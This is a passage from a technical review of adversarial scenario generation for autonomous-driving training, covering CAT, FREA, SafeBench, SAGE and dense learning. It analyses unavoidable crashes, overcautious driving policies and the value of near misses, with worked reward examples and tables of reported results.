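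Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight training runs per method. They trained on 500 randomly chosen scenes and tested on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 attacks from their own generator, Adv-BMT. Adv-BMT places a new car at the moment of collision and works backwards to find a plausible path to that point. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that policies tend to do best against the generator they trained with, so testing CAT on attacks from a different generator is more informative.

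| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, Adv-BMT attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 14% | 30% |
| CAT, fixed batch | 14% | 29% |
| CAT, new attacks during training | 10% | 22% |
| Adv-BMT, fixed batch | 11% | 25% |
| Adv-BMT, new attacks during training | 9% | 22% |

The fixed CAT batch barely helped here, while closed-loop CAT reduced crashes by more than a quarter in both tests. So the benefit of closed-loop training extends beyond CAT's own attacks.

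The Adv-BMT rows complicate the explanation. Training on a fixed batch of Adv-BMT's attacks gave most of the improvement, and generating new ones during training added only two or three points. This is probably because Adv-BMT's attacks are more varied, coming from different directions and at different moments. When Liu and colleagues had CAT produce six attacks per scene, they got practically the same path every time, as one would expect from a program that always picks the highest-scoring one.

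A fixed CAT batch therefore contains one attack per scene, and the policy can learn to evade that specific attack. In closed-loop training, the policy's drives change, which changes the scores, so the same scene yields different attacks. Part of CAT's gain may come from this added variety rather than from targeting the policy's current weaknesses. Training on an equally varied fixed batch from CAT could separate the two effects, for instance with paths drawn at random in proportion to their scores.

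### What the score leaves out

CAT uses a single attacking vehicle, on the grounds that most accidents involve two road users. The attacker is always a motor vehicle, because pedestrians and cyclists would need a different predictor. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the score to several attacking vehicles and used a language model to write the function that selects them. Against a trained policy, one randomly selected vehicle caused a crash in 22% of scenes, one chosen by the function in 45%, two in 51%, and three in 55%. Adding more made no difference. These results suggest that the choice of attacker matters a great deal, and CAT relies on the dataset's labels to make it.

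Adding a second attacking vehicle also made training more effective. In ordinary traffic, the policy trained on recordings crashed in 22.6% of scenes, compared with 13.3% after training with one attacking vehicle and 8.8% with two. In tests with one attacking vehicle, the policy trained with two still crashed less often than the policy trained with one (18.0% against 22.8%). Route completion in ordinary traffic was three points lower after training with two than with one. Mei and colleagues suspect this reflects more conservative driving, but the difference is within the spread of their three runs, so it is only weak evidence of that.

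A more basic problem is that the attacking vehicle, like the cars in log replay, can't react once the episode starts. If the ego vehicle stops in the attacker's path, the policy may receive a penalty for stopping somewhere that would have been safe on a real road. As with KING's fixed paths, an attack can also miss a policy that arrives slightly late, and the policy then receives its full reward without having detected any danger. Later attacks on the same scene can correct for the new timing only after the new drive has entered the buffer.

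The score also counts only collisions. A path that misses every stored drive by ten centimetres scores zero, as does one that stays a street away, and closeness matters only if all the candidates miss. CAT can therefore choose an unlikely path that collides with one old drive over a near miss that would teach the policy to keep its distance. The score doesn't distinguish a light scrape from a head-on crash either, or a crash that the ego vehicle causes from one in which another car hits it from behind.

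CAT chooses base scenes at random, which is simple but wasteful. A scene that the policy always passes gets as many episodes as one that it fails half the time. The mix of dangers also follows the mix in the data. If only four of the 400 scenes contained a roundabout, 1% of the training episodes would include one, however badly the policy handled roundabouts. Stoler and colleagues describe a simple curriculum in CAT that raises the chance of altering the chosen scene as training progresses. The curriculum doesn't affect which scene is chosen.

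Finally, CAT doesn't check that a crash was avoidable. KING used its expert for this and STRIVE used its second search, but CAT has only the traffic prior, which rates how ordinary a movement is, not whether the ego vehicle can escape it. A car that is already alongside may be unable to avoid an ordinary lane change, and the discount on late collisions makes CAT more likely to choose such sudden attacks. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that unavoidable crashes give the policy no useful signal and make it overcautious.

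They also make the test results harder to interpret. The best policy in CAT's original experiment still crashed in 28% of attack scenarios, but we can't tell how much it could still improve without knowing how many of those crashes were avoidable.

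## FREA and SafeBench: unavoidable crashes and overcautious driving

A policy can become overcautious even if every crash in its training was avoidable. Reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that gets the most reward given how often danger occurs in training, and adversarial training makes danger far more common than it is in real driving. An example with a single decision shows the effect.

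### A merge with the wrong odds

A car waits at the end of a slip road beside a gap in the traffic. If it goes and the driver behind the gap behaves normally, the policy earns 10 points. If that driver attacks by speeding up to close the gap, the cars collide and the policy loses 100. Waiting for a much larger gap earns 2 points either way, because the car arrives late. Suppose also that an attack looks like ordinary traffic until it is too late to react. If a share $p$ of episodes contains an attack, going earns on average

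$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

This is more than 2 only while $p$ is below 8/110, or about 7.3%.

With attacks in 30% of training episodes, going averages −23, so the policy learns to wait, which is the correct solution to the training problem. But if only 0.1% of such merges on real roads go wrong this way, going would average 9.89, and the policy gives up nearly eight points every time it waits. Under the strict min-max objective, waiting would be the best choice however rare attacks are.

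Whether a policy is overcautious depends on the penalty assigned to a crash. If a crash loses $L$ points instead of 100, the threshold becomes $8/(10+L)$. At $L = 10{,}000$ it falls to 0.08%, so waiting is the better choice even at the real rate of 0.1%. A simulator's default reward, such as MetaDrive's one-point penalty, is hardly a serious estimate of how bad a crash is.

### What warning signs change

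The merging policy waits everywhere because it can't tell the two kinds of traffic apart. Now suppose it can see the other car accelerate before it has to decide, and that this happens in 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless merges. With attacks still in 30% of training episodes, the sums come out differently:

| What the policy sees | Chance of an attack | Average for going | Average for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
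| The other car accelerates | 88.5% | −87.4 | 2 |
| It does not accelerate | 4.3% | 5.3 | 2 |

The policy now learns to wait when the other car accelerates and to go when it doesn't. At the real attack rate, it would wait at about 5% of merges and crash in one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 for a policy that always goes.

This works only if the policy can observe the sign. KING's policy took a single still image as input, so it could not detect acceleration. Sudden attacks, which CAT's scoring favours, also give the policy less to observe. This also fails if attacks occur in more than about 43% of episodes, because merging is then too risky even when no acceleration is visible, and the policy goes back to waiting everywhere.

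### Do unavoidable crashes make a policy cautious?

Mei and colleagues attribute overcautious driving partly to crashes that no driver could have avoided. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) makes the milder claim that such crashes make it harder for a policy to learn the right evasive moves.

The merge example supports the milder claim. Suppose that in 20% of episodes a truck hits the ego vehicle whatever it does, for a reward of −100, and that the other episodes are harmless. Going then averages 0.8 × 10 − 20 = −12, and waiting averages 0.8 × 2 − 20 = −18.4. Going is still better, but its lead shrinks from 8 points to 6.4 because the choice makes no difference in a fifth of the episodes. Training becomes slower and noisier without changing which action is best.

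Discounting complicates this a little. Most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight, so a policy can gain by postponing a crash it can't prevent. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps per second, a 100-point crash penalty that comes three seconds later counts as only about 74 points. Rewards for progress favor going instead, because the car covers more ground before the truck hits it.

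Policies do learn caution when the car is in danger only if it moves. Suppose the attacking vehicle rams anything that leaves the slip road, and no steering or braking can prevent the crash once the car starts to merge. A car that stays put is safe, so the policy faces the original choice between −100 and 2. A filter that removes unsolvable scenarios would keep this one, because a policy can pass it by waiting. In STRIVE's roundabout scenario, the car likewise escaped by never entering. Removing unsolvable scenarios therefore saves training time but keeps many of the episodes that teach a policy to wait. To remove those too, a filter would have to check that the car can still avoid a crash after it starts to move.

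### The trade-off in SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which came before FREA, reported a trade-off between driving well in ordinary situations and in dangerous ones. Its test platform, built in CARLA, covers eight situations that often precede crashes, such as an unprotected left turn or a car running a red light, with ten routes for each. Four generators produced 3,140 scenarios, of which the researchers kept the 2,352 that made at least two of four driving policies crash.

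Each policy had been trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and only on ordinary scenarios. The overall score combines ten measures, including crashes, route completion, travel time and traffic violations.

| Learning algorithm | Score, ordinary | Score, dangerous | Crash rate, dangerous | Time per completed route, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78.0% | 20.9 s |
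| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 82.9% | 16.8 s |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78.3% | 17.6 s |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60.3% | 18.0 s |

Xu and colleagues point out that SAC did best in ordinary traffic and worst in dangerous scenarios, while PPO did best in dangerous scenarios but worse than SAC and TD3 in ordinary traffic. Compared with SAC, PPO scored 0.014 points lower in ordinary traffic and 0.125 points higher in dangerous scenarios, a small loss for a much larger gain. DDPG did badly in both settings. The researchers report no error bars.

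The choice of scenarios also affected the ranking. At least one generator tuned its attacks against a policy trained with SAC, which may explain part of SAC's poor result. The rule for keeping scenarios put policies that fail in the same places as the others at a disadvantage.

The policies in the table had very little warning of danger because each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turning, and a signal for a vehicle in front. A car approaching from the side may not appear in these numbers, so crash rates around 80% are unsurprising. Xu and colleagues see a conflict between speed and safety because SAC finished its routes fastest and crashed most, but DDPG was the slowest and crashed almost as often. The times also leave out unfinished routes, so a policy that stood still until time ran out would not be recorded as slow.

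Since none of these policies trained on dangerous scenarios, SafeBench compares learning algorithms. It can't show what adversarial training does to ordinary driving.

### FREA: leaving the ego vehicle a way out

Chen and colleagues built FREA on the SafeBench platform to generate attacks that a good driver could survive. FREA relies on the largest feasible region, the set of situations from which at least one way of driving avoids a collision. A car travelling at 10 metres per second is inside the region when it is 30 metres behind a stopped truck, because it can brake in time, but it is outside the region when it is only 2 metres behind.

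To define the region, they give each situation $s$ a number $h(s)$. It is −1 if every other vehicle is more than 0.1 metres from the ego vehicle and 18 if any is closer. The value of a situation is then

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is a way of driving the ego vehicle from $s$ onward. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks the drive whose worst moment is least bad. The region contains every situation with $V^*(s) \le 0$.

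Nobody can try every way of driving, so Chen and colleagues estimated the values from 300,000 samples of simulated driving. Two existing driving policies each supplied 100,000 samples in ordinary traffic. The other 100,000 came from one of these policies, a rule-based expert, while unrestricted vehicles attacked it. The data therefore include both escapes and crashes.

One network, $Q$, rates an action in a situation, and another, $V$, rates the situation itself. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the training target for $Q$ is

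$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\}, \qquad \gamma = 0.98$$

This rates each step about as bad as the worse of the current state and what follows, so high values spread backwards from a crash to the moments that led to it. The second network, $V$, learns to match $Q$ for the recorded actions, but its training penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates. If one driver braked in time and another crashed from nearly the same position, $V$ ends up close to the value for the driver who braked.

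The estimate can account only for escapes that resemble something in the data, which matters for the attacks. If neither driver ever swerved out of trouble, the estimate would probably treat a crash as unavoidable when only a swerve could prevent it.

The choice of 18 also matters because the network averages over outcomes it can't predict. With perfect knowledge, only the sign of the value would count. A situation that ends in contact with probability $q$ gets a value near $18q - (1-q)$, which turns positive once $q$ passes about 5%. Chen and colleagues picked 18 because it kept the average value near zero, which helps training, rather than because they considered 5% an acceptable risk. They acknowledge that the region is unstable under different settings and attribute this mainly to limited data.

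### How the region restrains the attacker

Vehicles within 25 metres of the ego vehicle take turns as attackers, and one learned policy controls them all. An attacker earns reward for approaching a point on the ego vehicle's route, plus 15 points for coming within two metres of that point. It loses 15 points for hitting other traffic and gets nothing for hitting the ego vehicle.

The learning algorithm works with advantages: how much better an action is than the average action in that situation. FREA switches between two of them:

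$$A = \begin{cases} A_r & \text{if } V^*(s) \le 0 \text{ and } V^*(s') \le 0 \\ -A_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_r$ is the advantage in attack reward, and $A_h$ measures how much the step worsened the ego vehicle's chances of escape. As long as the ego vehicle has a way out before and after the step, the attacker learns to get in its way. Once the ego vehicle has no way out, the attack reward is ignored and the attacker learns to give it one again. The paper prints the second term without the minus sign, which would reverse the effect it describes. A simpler version subtracts a penalty from the attack reward whenever the ego vehicle leaves the region, but a large enough attack reward can still outweigh the penalty.

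Chen and colleagues tested the attackers against the rule-based expert at intersections in two CARLA towns. The distances in the table are those between the attacker and the ego vehicle when the ego vehicle first left the region, and they cover only episodes that ended in a collision.

| Attackers | Crash rate, Town05 | Crash rate, Town02 | Distance, Town05 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
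| Unrestricted | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| With a penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

FREA produced fewer near misses than unrestricted attackers but more than ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues counted near misses by time-to-collision and by post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle passing a point and another reaching it. FREA produced about as many as the penalty version by both measures, but the penalty version caused more crashes.

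The fall in crashes is convincing because the same expert drove in every row. It is less clear whether the remaining crashes were avoidable. The distances come from the same learned region that trained FREA's attackers, so they would look good even if the region were wrong. The crash rates are also consistent with 4 crashes in 80 episodes and 4 in 70, so each of FREA's distances may be an average over only four collisions. Testing a second driver against the same attacks, as KING did with its expert, would have independently checked whether the crashes were avoidable.

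Attacks that leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid a crash can still teach its policy to wait. Much of what FREA's attackers do is obstruct the vehicle, and the best response is often to stop. In one example, an attacker cuts across the ego vehicle's right turn and forces it to stop, and then another vehicle takes over the attack. The researchers also show a failure in which attackers jam an intersection. In Town05, the expert needed 67 seconds per completed route among FREA's attackers, compared with 55 in ordinary traffic.

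### What policies learned from FREA's attacks

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues trained new driving policies with PPO in three kinds of traffic and tested each in ordinary traffic and among FREA's attackers.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary (Town05 / Town02) | Time per completed route, ordinary (Town05 / Town02) | Crash rate, FREA attackers (Town05 / Town02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% / 39% | 68 s / 57 s | 39% / 79% |
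| Unrestricted attackers | 17% / 40% | 66 s / 63 s | 36% / 79% |
| FREA attackers | 3% / 40% | 75 s / 56 s | 31% / 73% |

In Town05, training with FREA cut crashes in ordinary traffic from 11% to 3%, and the policy took 10% longer to drive its routes. In Town02, neither changed much. The policy slowed down in the town where it became safer, which may be overcaution or sensible driving. The experiment did not record whether anything was in the way when the policy slowed, so it cannot distinguish between the two. Some of the extra time could also come from finishing harder routes, because the FREA policy left 1% of the route distance uncompleted, compared with 4% for the policy trained in ordinary traffic.

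If unavoidable crashes made policies overcautious, the policy trained among unrestricted attackers (middle row) should have been slow and safe. In Town05 it crashed more often than the ordinarily trained policy and was slightly faster. In Town02 it was six seconds slower but no safer. It seems more likely that the training was wasted than that it taught the policy caution.

These results are all tentative. The researchers averaged ten test runs but mention no repeated training, so the drop from 11% to 3% may be partly due to a lucky training run. The last column is also a problem for FREA, because the policy still crashed in 73% of Town02 tests after training on these attacks. Either the policy was far from mastering attacks that a good driver could survive, or many of the attacks were not survivable.

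### Measuring overcaution directly

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* reports average speed in unaltered traffic for four kinds of training. The paper's generator, SAGE, can be adjusted to produce more realistic or more aggressive attacks. The researchers trained policies with TD3 on 300 Waymo scenes and tested them on 70 others. The table gives the results. Its last column is the paper's count of safety violations minus crashes, which is roughly the number of times the car drove off the road.

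| Training traffic | Average speed | Route completion | Crash rate | Off-road events per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 9.03 m/s | 72% | 23% | 0.27 |
| Rule-based attacks | 6.00 m/s | 63% | 13% | 0.39 |
| CAT | 7.21 m/s | 67% | 18% | 0.32 |
| SAGE | 9.27 m/s | 77% | 16% | 0.32 |

Training on rule-based attacks made the policy a third slower than training on recordings, and CAT made it a fifth slower. CAT's original experiment showed almost no such drawback, but it measured route completion. The slower policies crashed less but left the road more often, so some of their lost route completion comes from bad steering rather than waiting. Total violations hardly changed for any policy.

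The merge example implies that policies should be slowest when trained against the attacks that succeed most often. This holds for the rule-based attacks, which made an ordinarily trained policy crash in 66% of scenes, compared with 30% for CAT and 28% for SAGE at full strength. But the CAT and SAGE rates are too close to explain why the SAGE-trained policy drove two metres per second faster. CAT's attackers crossed lane lines and made unnatural turns far more often than SAGE's, and such moves are hard to anticipate. SAGE's training also built up gradually. No run tested these two differences separately, so we can't tell which one kept the SAGE-trained policy fast.

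A policy can also become much safer while losing little speed. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE-RL, which is unrelated to SAGE. A learned model predicts the risk of a crash a few steps ahead and estimates its own uncertainty. When the combined figure passes a threshold, an expert policy takes over, and the learner imitates it most strongly where the expert's action seems much better than its own. Training also penalises predicted risk, but the penalty weakens whenever average risk is below a target, which reduces the incentive to slow down further once the policy is safe enough.

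On 100 held-out Waymo scenes, SAGE-RL crashed in 8.8% of ordinary scenes and 13.2% of attacks, compared with 21.2% and 43.8% for a policy trained with plain SAC. SAGE-RL was 5% slower in both. In the examples shown, the expert often changed lanes instead of only braking, which may be why the slowdown was so small. Hu and colleagues describe no version of SAGE-RL trained without attacks, so it's unclear how much of the slowdown comes from adversarial training.

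Average speed doesn't distinguish needless waits from sensible ones. Some 2026 work outside adversarial training does. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how often a car moves off again after a stop, and how much the length of its stops differs from a human driver's. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades stopping distance behind a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and counts one to three metres as normal. The open-source driving system Autoware.Universe never stopped closer than 3.8 metres, and in 98% of its stops it was more than five metres away. In a third of the 252 runs it drove past without stopping or making contact, so an average over all the runs would hide both the long stopping distances and the runs with no stop.

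### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary traffic into training. KING's batches were 60% ordinary and 40% dangerous scenes, and Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Both mixtures have a far larger share of dangerous scenes than the 7.3% at which, in the merge example, going becomes worthwhile without a warning. At these proportions, ordinary scenes help mainly by showing the policy what harmless traffic looks like, so that it can learn to distinguish it from dangerous traffic.

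*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) used a smaller share of adversarial data. It fine-tuned route planners on pairs of paths, one preferred and one rejected, with about 10% of the pairs from adversarial scenarios in one version and 25% in another. The paper reports that ordinary driving was still comfortable by the end of training, but the failure rate when a car ahead braked hard stayed at about 51%. To keep the ride comfortable, the preferred paths never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, so the planner did not learn to make an emergency stop when the car ahead braked at more than twice that rate.

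Another option is to weaken the attacker. If an attack at the merge causes only a hard brake with a 20-point penalty, going remains better than waiting until attacks reach 27% of episodes. SAGE starts with mild attacks in 10% of episodes and raises both their strength and their frequency, reaching 90% of episodes halfway through training. The policy can therefore learn to drive normally before attacks dominate. At the final attack rate, though, the merging car would wait everywhere, so SAGE's high speed must also depend on attacks that often fail or that the policy can predict. ADV-0 softens the worst case by sampling attacks at random.

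Developers can also test for overcaution during training and reject policies that fail. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for driving models that work from images and text. After each round of training on failures, the rate of unnecessary braking can be at most 0.05 above the original model's, and the car must move off again in at least 90% of the cases where the expert did. Adversarial training could use a similar rule for speed. If the rule rejected policies more than 10% slower than the policy trained on recordings, SAGE's policy would have passed and CAT's would have failed.

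## Dense learning: balancing crashes, near misses and ordinary driving

Mixing ordinary and dangerous scenes means choosing how much of each to use, and dangerous scenes include both crashes and near misses. Most are near misses, in which a car brakes late or swerves and avoids contact. In Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, says near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. Uneventful driving is far more common than either.

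Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the underlying problem the curse of rarity: safety-critical events are rare, and they occur in a space with very many variables. The number of variables makes the rarity worse, because a crash depends on the positions, speeds and intentions of several road users. Even a hundred recorded crashes may contain no two alike.

As a driving policy improves, it has fewer crashes to learn from. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, or one per 780,000 miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind that count, found that highly automated vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to their crashes. An improved policy could therefore probably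 have done little about many of the crashes that remain.

### What one crash in a thousand does to training

Suppose a policy crashes in one episode out of 1,000. A batch of 1,000 episodes then has a 37% chance of containing no crash, a 37% chance of containing one, and a 26% chance of containing more. The measured crash rate is therefore zero, correct, or at least twice too high. With $n$ episodes and a crash probability of $p$, the typical error as a share of the true rate is

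$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Getting this down to 10% takes about 100,000 episodes. If crashes happen once in a million episodes, it takes 100 million.

Learning has the same problem. A reinforcement learning algorithm averages over episodes to find its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. Say that a crash pushes the policy by 1 unit in a useful direction, and that every other episode pushes it at random, by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average push is $p$, and the noise in that average is

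$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + (1-p)\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If ordinary episodes add no noise, the useful push equals the noise after about 1,000 episodes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this takes about 11,000 episodes. Each ordinary episode pushes only a tenth as hard as a crash, but there are 999 of them for every crash, so together they contribute ten times as much variance as the crash does. Setting their pushes to zero would leave the average push unchanged and make training eleven times as efficient.

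This works only if the ordinary episodes really have nothing to teach.

### A method built for testing

Researchers at Michigan used this idea in 2023, in a method called dense deep reinforcement learning. They built it to test finished vehicles by training the surrounding traffic. Simulated cars learned from recorded driving when to attack the vehicle under test and with which manoeuvre, so testers did not have to wait for something to go wrong. Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that this can make testing thousands of times faster. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* describes results from simulation and test tracks, and reports that the method can handle roads with several highways, intersections and roundabouts.

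The method edits the record of each drive before learning from it. For example, in a minute of driving recorded at ten steps per second, another car might come dangerously close during steps 310 to 325 and again during steps 540 to 550. The method removes all the other steps and connects step 325 directly to step 540. Many learning algorithms pass information about an outcome backwards one step at a time, so information about a crash at step 550 reaches the end of the earlier encounter after 11 steps instead of 225. Removing the other steps also removes the noise they would add to learning.

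Testers still need the crash rate in normal traffic, which an aggressive simulation would overstate. Importance weights correct for this. If the simulation makes a sudden cut-in 100 times as likely as it is in real traffic, each crash that follows from one counts as a hundredth of a crash. The estimate is then correct on average and much less noisy than one from simulating normal traffic.

When the method trains an attacking car for testing, it can drop every quiet moment, because the car needs to learn only when and how to attack. It can't safely do this when training a driving policy, which also has to learn to hold its lane, keep up its speed and move off from a junction. The policy learns these skills in quiet moments, so if training dropped all of those moments, nothing would train it to drive well between emergencies.

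### Crashes plus near misses

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues turned dense learning into a training method. They put their code online in July 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* and published the paper of that name in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

The stagnation in the title comes from what Liu calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure, simulate variations of it and train the policy until it handles them. Later, another side of the same failure appears, or a new one. Developers could design a new neural network, which is slow and expensive, or they could change the training data. According to Michigan Engineering, the usual instinct is to add many crashes to the data. The researchers found that training works better with crashes and near misses together, because a near miss shows the vehicle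 getting through a dangerous situation. According to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, their framework also generates such situations in simulation and gives them priority.

At Mcity, the approach improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90%, though one Michigan Engineering caption gives the figure as "up to 90%", which may mean it was the best of several results. Neither university account gives the baseline. If the comparison is with the vehicle before retraining, the 90% includes whatever crash data alone would have achieved. Isolating the contribution of the near misses would require a comparison with a policy trained only on crashes. A similar control in AdvSim showed that extra training without any generated attacks achieved most of the reduction in crashes.

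The number of tests also matters. If the vehicle crashed in 10 of 100 track encounters before training and in 1 of 100 afterwards, the measured reduction would be 90%, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The accounts don't include crash counts. They also omit travel times, so a reader can't tell whether the safer vehicle drove more slowly.

### Why a near miss might teach more

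A common form of reinforcement learning compares each episode's score with the batch average and reinforces the actions taken in episodes that scored higher. Suppose a crash scores −100 and a near miss scores 0. In a batch of only crashes, every episode equals the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. In a batch that is half crashes and half near misses, the average is −50. Each near miss is then 50 points above average and each crash 50 below, so the algorithm can favour what the policy did in the near misses.

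This may explain the seesaw. An algorithm that doesn't subtract the average will still learn from a batch of crashes, but only to avoid what it just did. It may stop swerving left and start swerving right, which can be just as bad. The network also uses the same parameters in every situation, so a change meant for one kind of encounter can worsen its behaviour in another.

Some other experiments fit this account. Hu and colleagues repeatedly exposed a standard reinforcement learner in CARLA to a hazard hidden from view. Its reward sometimes rose, but safety violations kept recurring even after long training. Their own system, SAGE-RL, which imitated an expert's responses, did better on the same hazard. The expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, so the comparison doesn't show that near misses alone would have been enough.

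Crash penalties can also teach the wrong behaviour when the training data hasn't been selected. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a baseline called TIRL-SAC, whose reward used an all-or-nothing penalty, had a collision rate of only 0.083 during training because it had learned to stay almost still. It completed hardly any of its route and had an extremely high number of collisions per kilometre. The fastest baseline averaged 25 kilometres per hour, with a collision rate of 0.293. Near misses would give a policy like TIRL-SAC examples of moving through danger without being penalised.

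Crash data can be enough when another source supplies the correct response. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs a trained policy on its training scenarios and collects only the drives in which it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. It then builds corrections for these failures and fine-tunes the policy on those corrections before a further round of reinforcement learning. KING's expert also supplied correct responses. Near misses are more valuable when there is no expert, because they are the only successful responses available.

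### Near misses as a measuring tool

Near misses also help developers see whether a policy is improving. Suppose a million test episodes contain 10 crashes and 10,000 near misses, and a new version of the policy reduces both by a fifth. The fall from 10 crashes to 8 could easily be chance, but the fall from 10,000 near misses to 8,000 is about fifteen times the expected random variation.

Statisticians express this as Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. For independent events, the information about the logarithm of their rate equals the expected number of events. Near misses therefore give a thousand times as much information about their own rate as crashes give about theirs. Using near misses to estimate the crash rate also requires knowing what share of dangerous encounters end in a crash. If that share is unknown, the 10 crashes are the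 only evidence for it, so including near misses doesn't improve the estimate of the crash rate.

The share may not stay the same when the policy changes. In real crash data, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A policy could halve its near misses by keeping more distance from the car in front and still be rear-ended nearly as often.

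### What counts as a near miss

The figure of a thousand near misses per crash depends on how a near miss is defined. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which searches for failures of an automated truck, counts an encounter as a near miss if time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds. It treats a failure as unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which its brakes cannot do.

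If the ego vehicle closes on a car ahead at a relative speed $\Delta v$ across a gap $g$, and the car ahead doesn't change speed, the braking it needs is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2g} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\mathrm{TTC}}$$

With a time-to-collision of 1.25 seconds, closing speeds of 2, 10 and 20 metres per second therefore require braking of 0.8, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The first is a vehicle creeping up to a queue, the second is a real emergency, and the third is a crash that this truck can't prevent by braking. Selecting training examples by time-to-collision alone would rank all three as equally dangerous, and in city traffic it could fill the training set with queuing vehicles. Adding required braking as a second measure separates the three cases, although it ignores swerving.

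The ratio also depends on what produces the traffic. One search method in the truck study generated 300 trajectories with nine collisions and ten near misses. Another, tested on a variation of the cut-in it had trained on, caused a collision in all 100 episodes. Near misses are common in ordinary simulated traffic, but a generator that searches for collisions may produce very few. FREA's attackers, which receive no reward for collisions, are a better source of near misses.

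### Choosing moments instead of episodes

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, object to fine-tuning on whole dangerous scenarios, because these mix moments that the policy already handles with moments from which it can no longer return to safety. Their method sorts moments into three groups. In the feasible set, the existing policy will stay safe. In the recoverable set, it would eventually fail, but a different response could bring the car back into the feasible set. In the third group, the car can no longer return to the feasible set.

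The method changes the policy only in the recoverable set. If $\pi(s)$ is the original policy's output in situation $s$, the edited output is

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

where $\delta(s)$ is a learned correction and the gate $g(s)$ is either 0 or 1. The original policy stays frozen, so when the gate is closed the car drives exactly as before. The correction earns a reward of 1 for getting the car back into the feasible set and nothing otherwise. Because later rewards count for less, it learns to get back quickly.

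To find the feasible set, Guan and Li let the original policy drive. If it finishes without a collision or leaving the road, they label every moment of the drive 1. If it fails, they label every moment up to the failure 0. A network $F$ learns to predict these labels, and a second network $G$ estimates whether the car can recover. The gate opens when $F$ is below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and closes once $F$ exceeds 0.9.

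This cut safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved the original driving performance in closed-loop simulation of urban driving scenarios from the nuPlan dataset. Guan and Li also prove that the edited policy stays safe after any disturbance that leaves the car in one of the first two sets. The proof assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result and that the two sets are known exactly, but the actual system has only the networks' estimates of the sets.

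This approach treats near misses differently from dense learning. If the original policy gets through an encounter and stays safe afterwards, the encounter belongs to its feasible set, and Guan and Li leave the policy's response unchanged. In dense learning, the same encounter is valuable training data. Much of the difference comes from chance. Without chance, a policy that survives an encounter once would always survive it, but in real traffic the other driver may brake slightly later next time. Suppose the policy escapes a situation in 60% of cases and crashes in the rest. A well-calibrated $F$ would be 0.6 there, which is too high to open the gate, so the policy would keep crashing in 40% of cases. Training on both outcomes could teach it to respond earlier.

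### When a chosen mixture distorts the odds

An even mix of crashes and near misses gives a learner the most contrast, but it misrepresents how often danger turns into a crash. Suppose a car ahead drifts toward the ego vehicle's lane. Braking hard at once loses 1 point of progress. Driving on leads to a near miss 999 times out of 1,000, with no penalty, and to a crash once, with a penalty of 200 points. Driving on therefore loses 0.2 points on average and is the better choice under this reward. In a training set with equal numbers of crashes and near misses, the average loss from driving on appears to be 100 points, so the policy learns to brake whenever a car drifts. This is the same kind of error as in the merge example, but here it comes from how the developer selected the data.

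Selection causes this error when it is based on outcome, because it then changes how risky a situation appears. If the developer instead replays every encounter with a drifting car 100 times as often, whatever the outcome, there is still one crash for every 999 near misses, and driving on still loses 0.2 points. The policy meets more drifting cars than it would on the road, but the best response to one is the same. Selecting by situation can still mislead a policy that can't tell the situations apart, such as KING's, which receives only a single still image.

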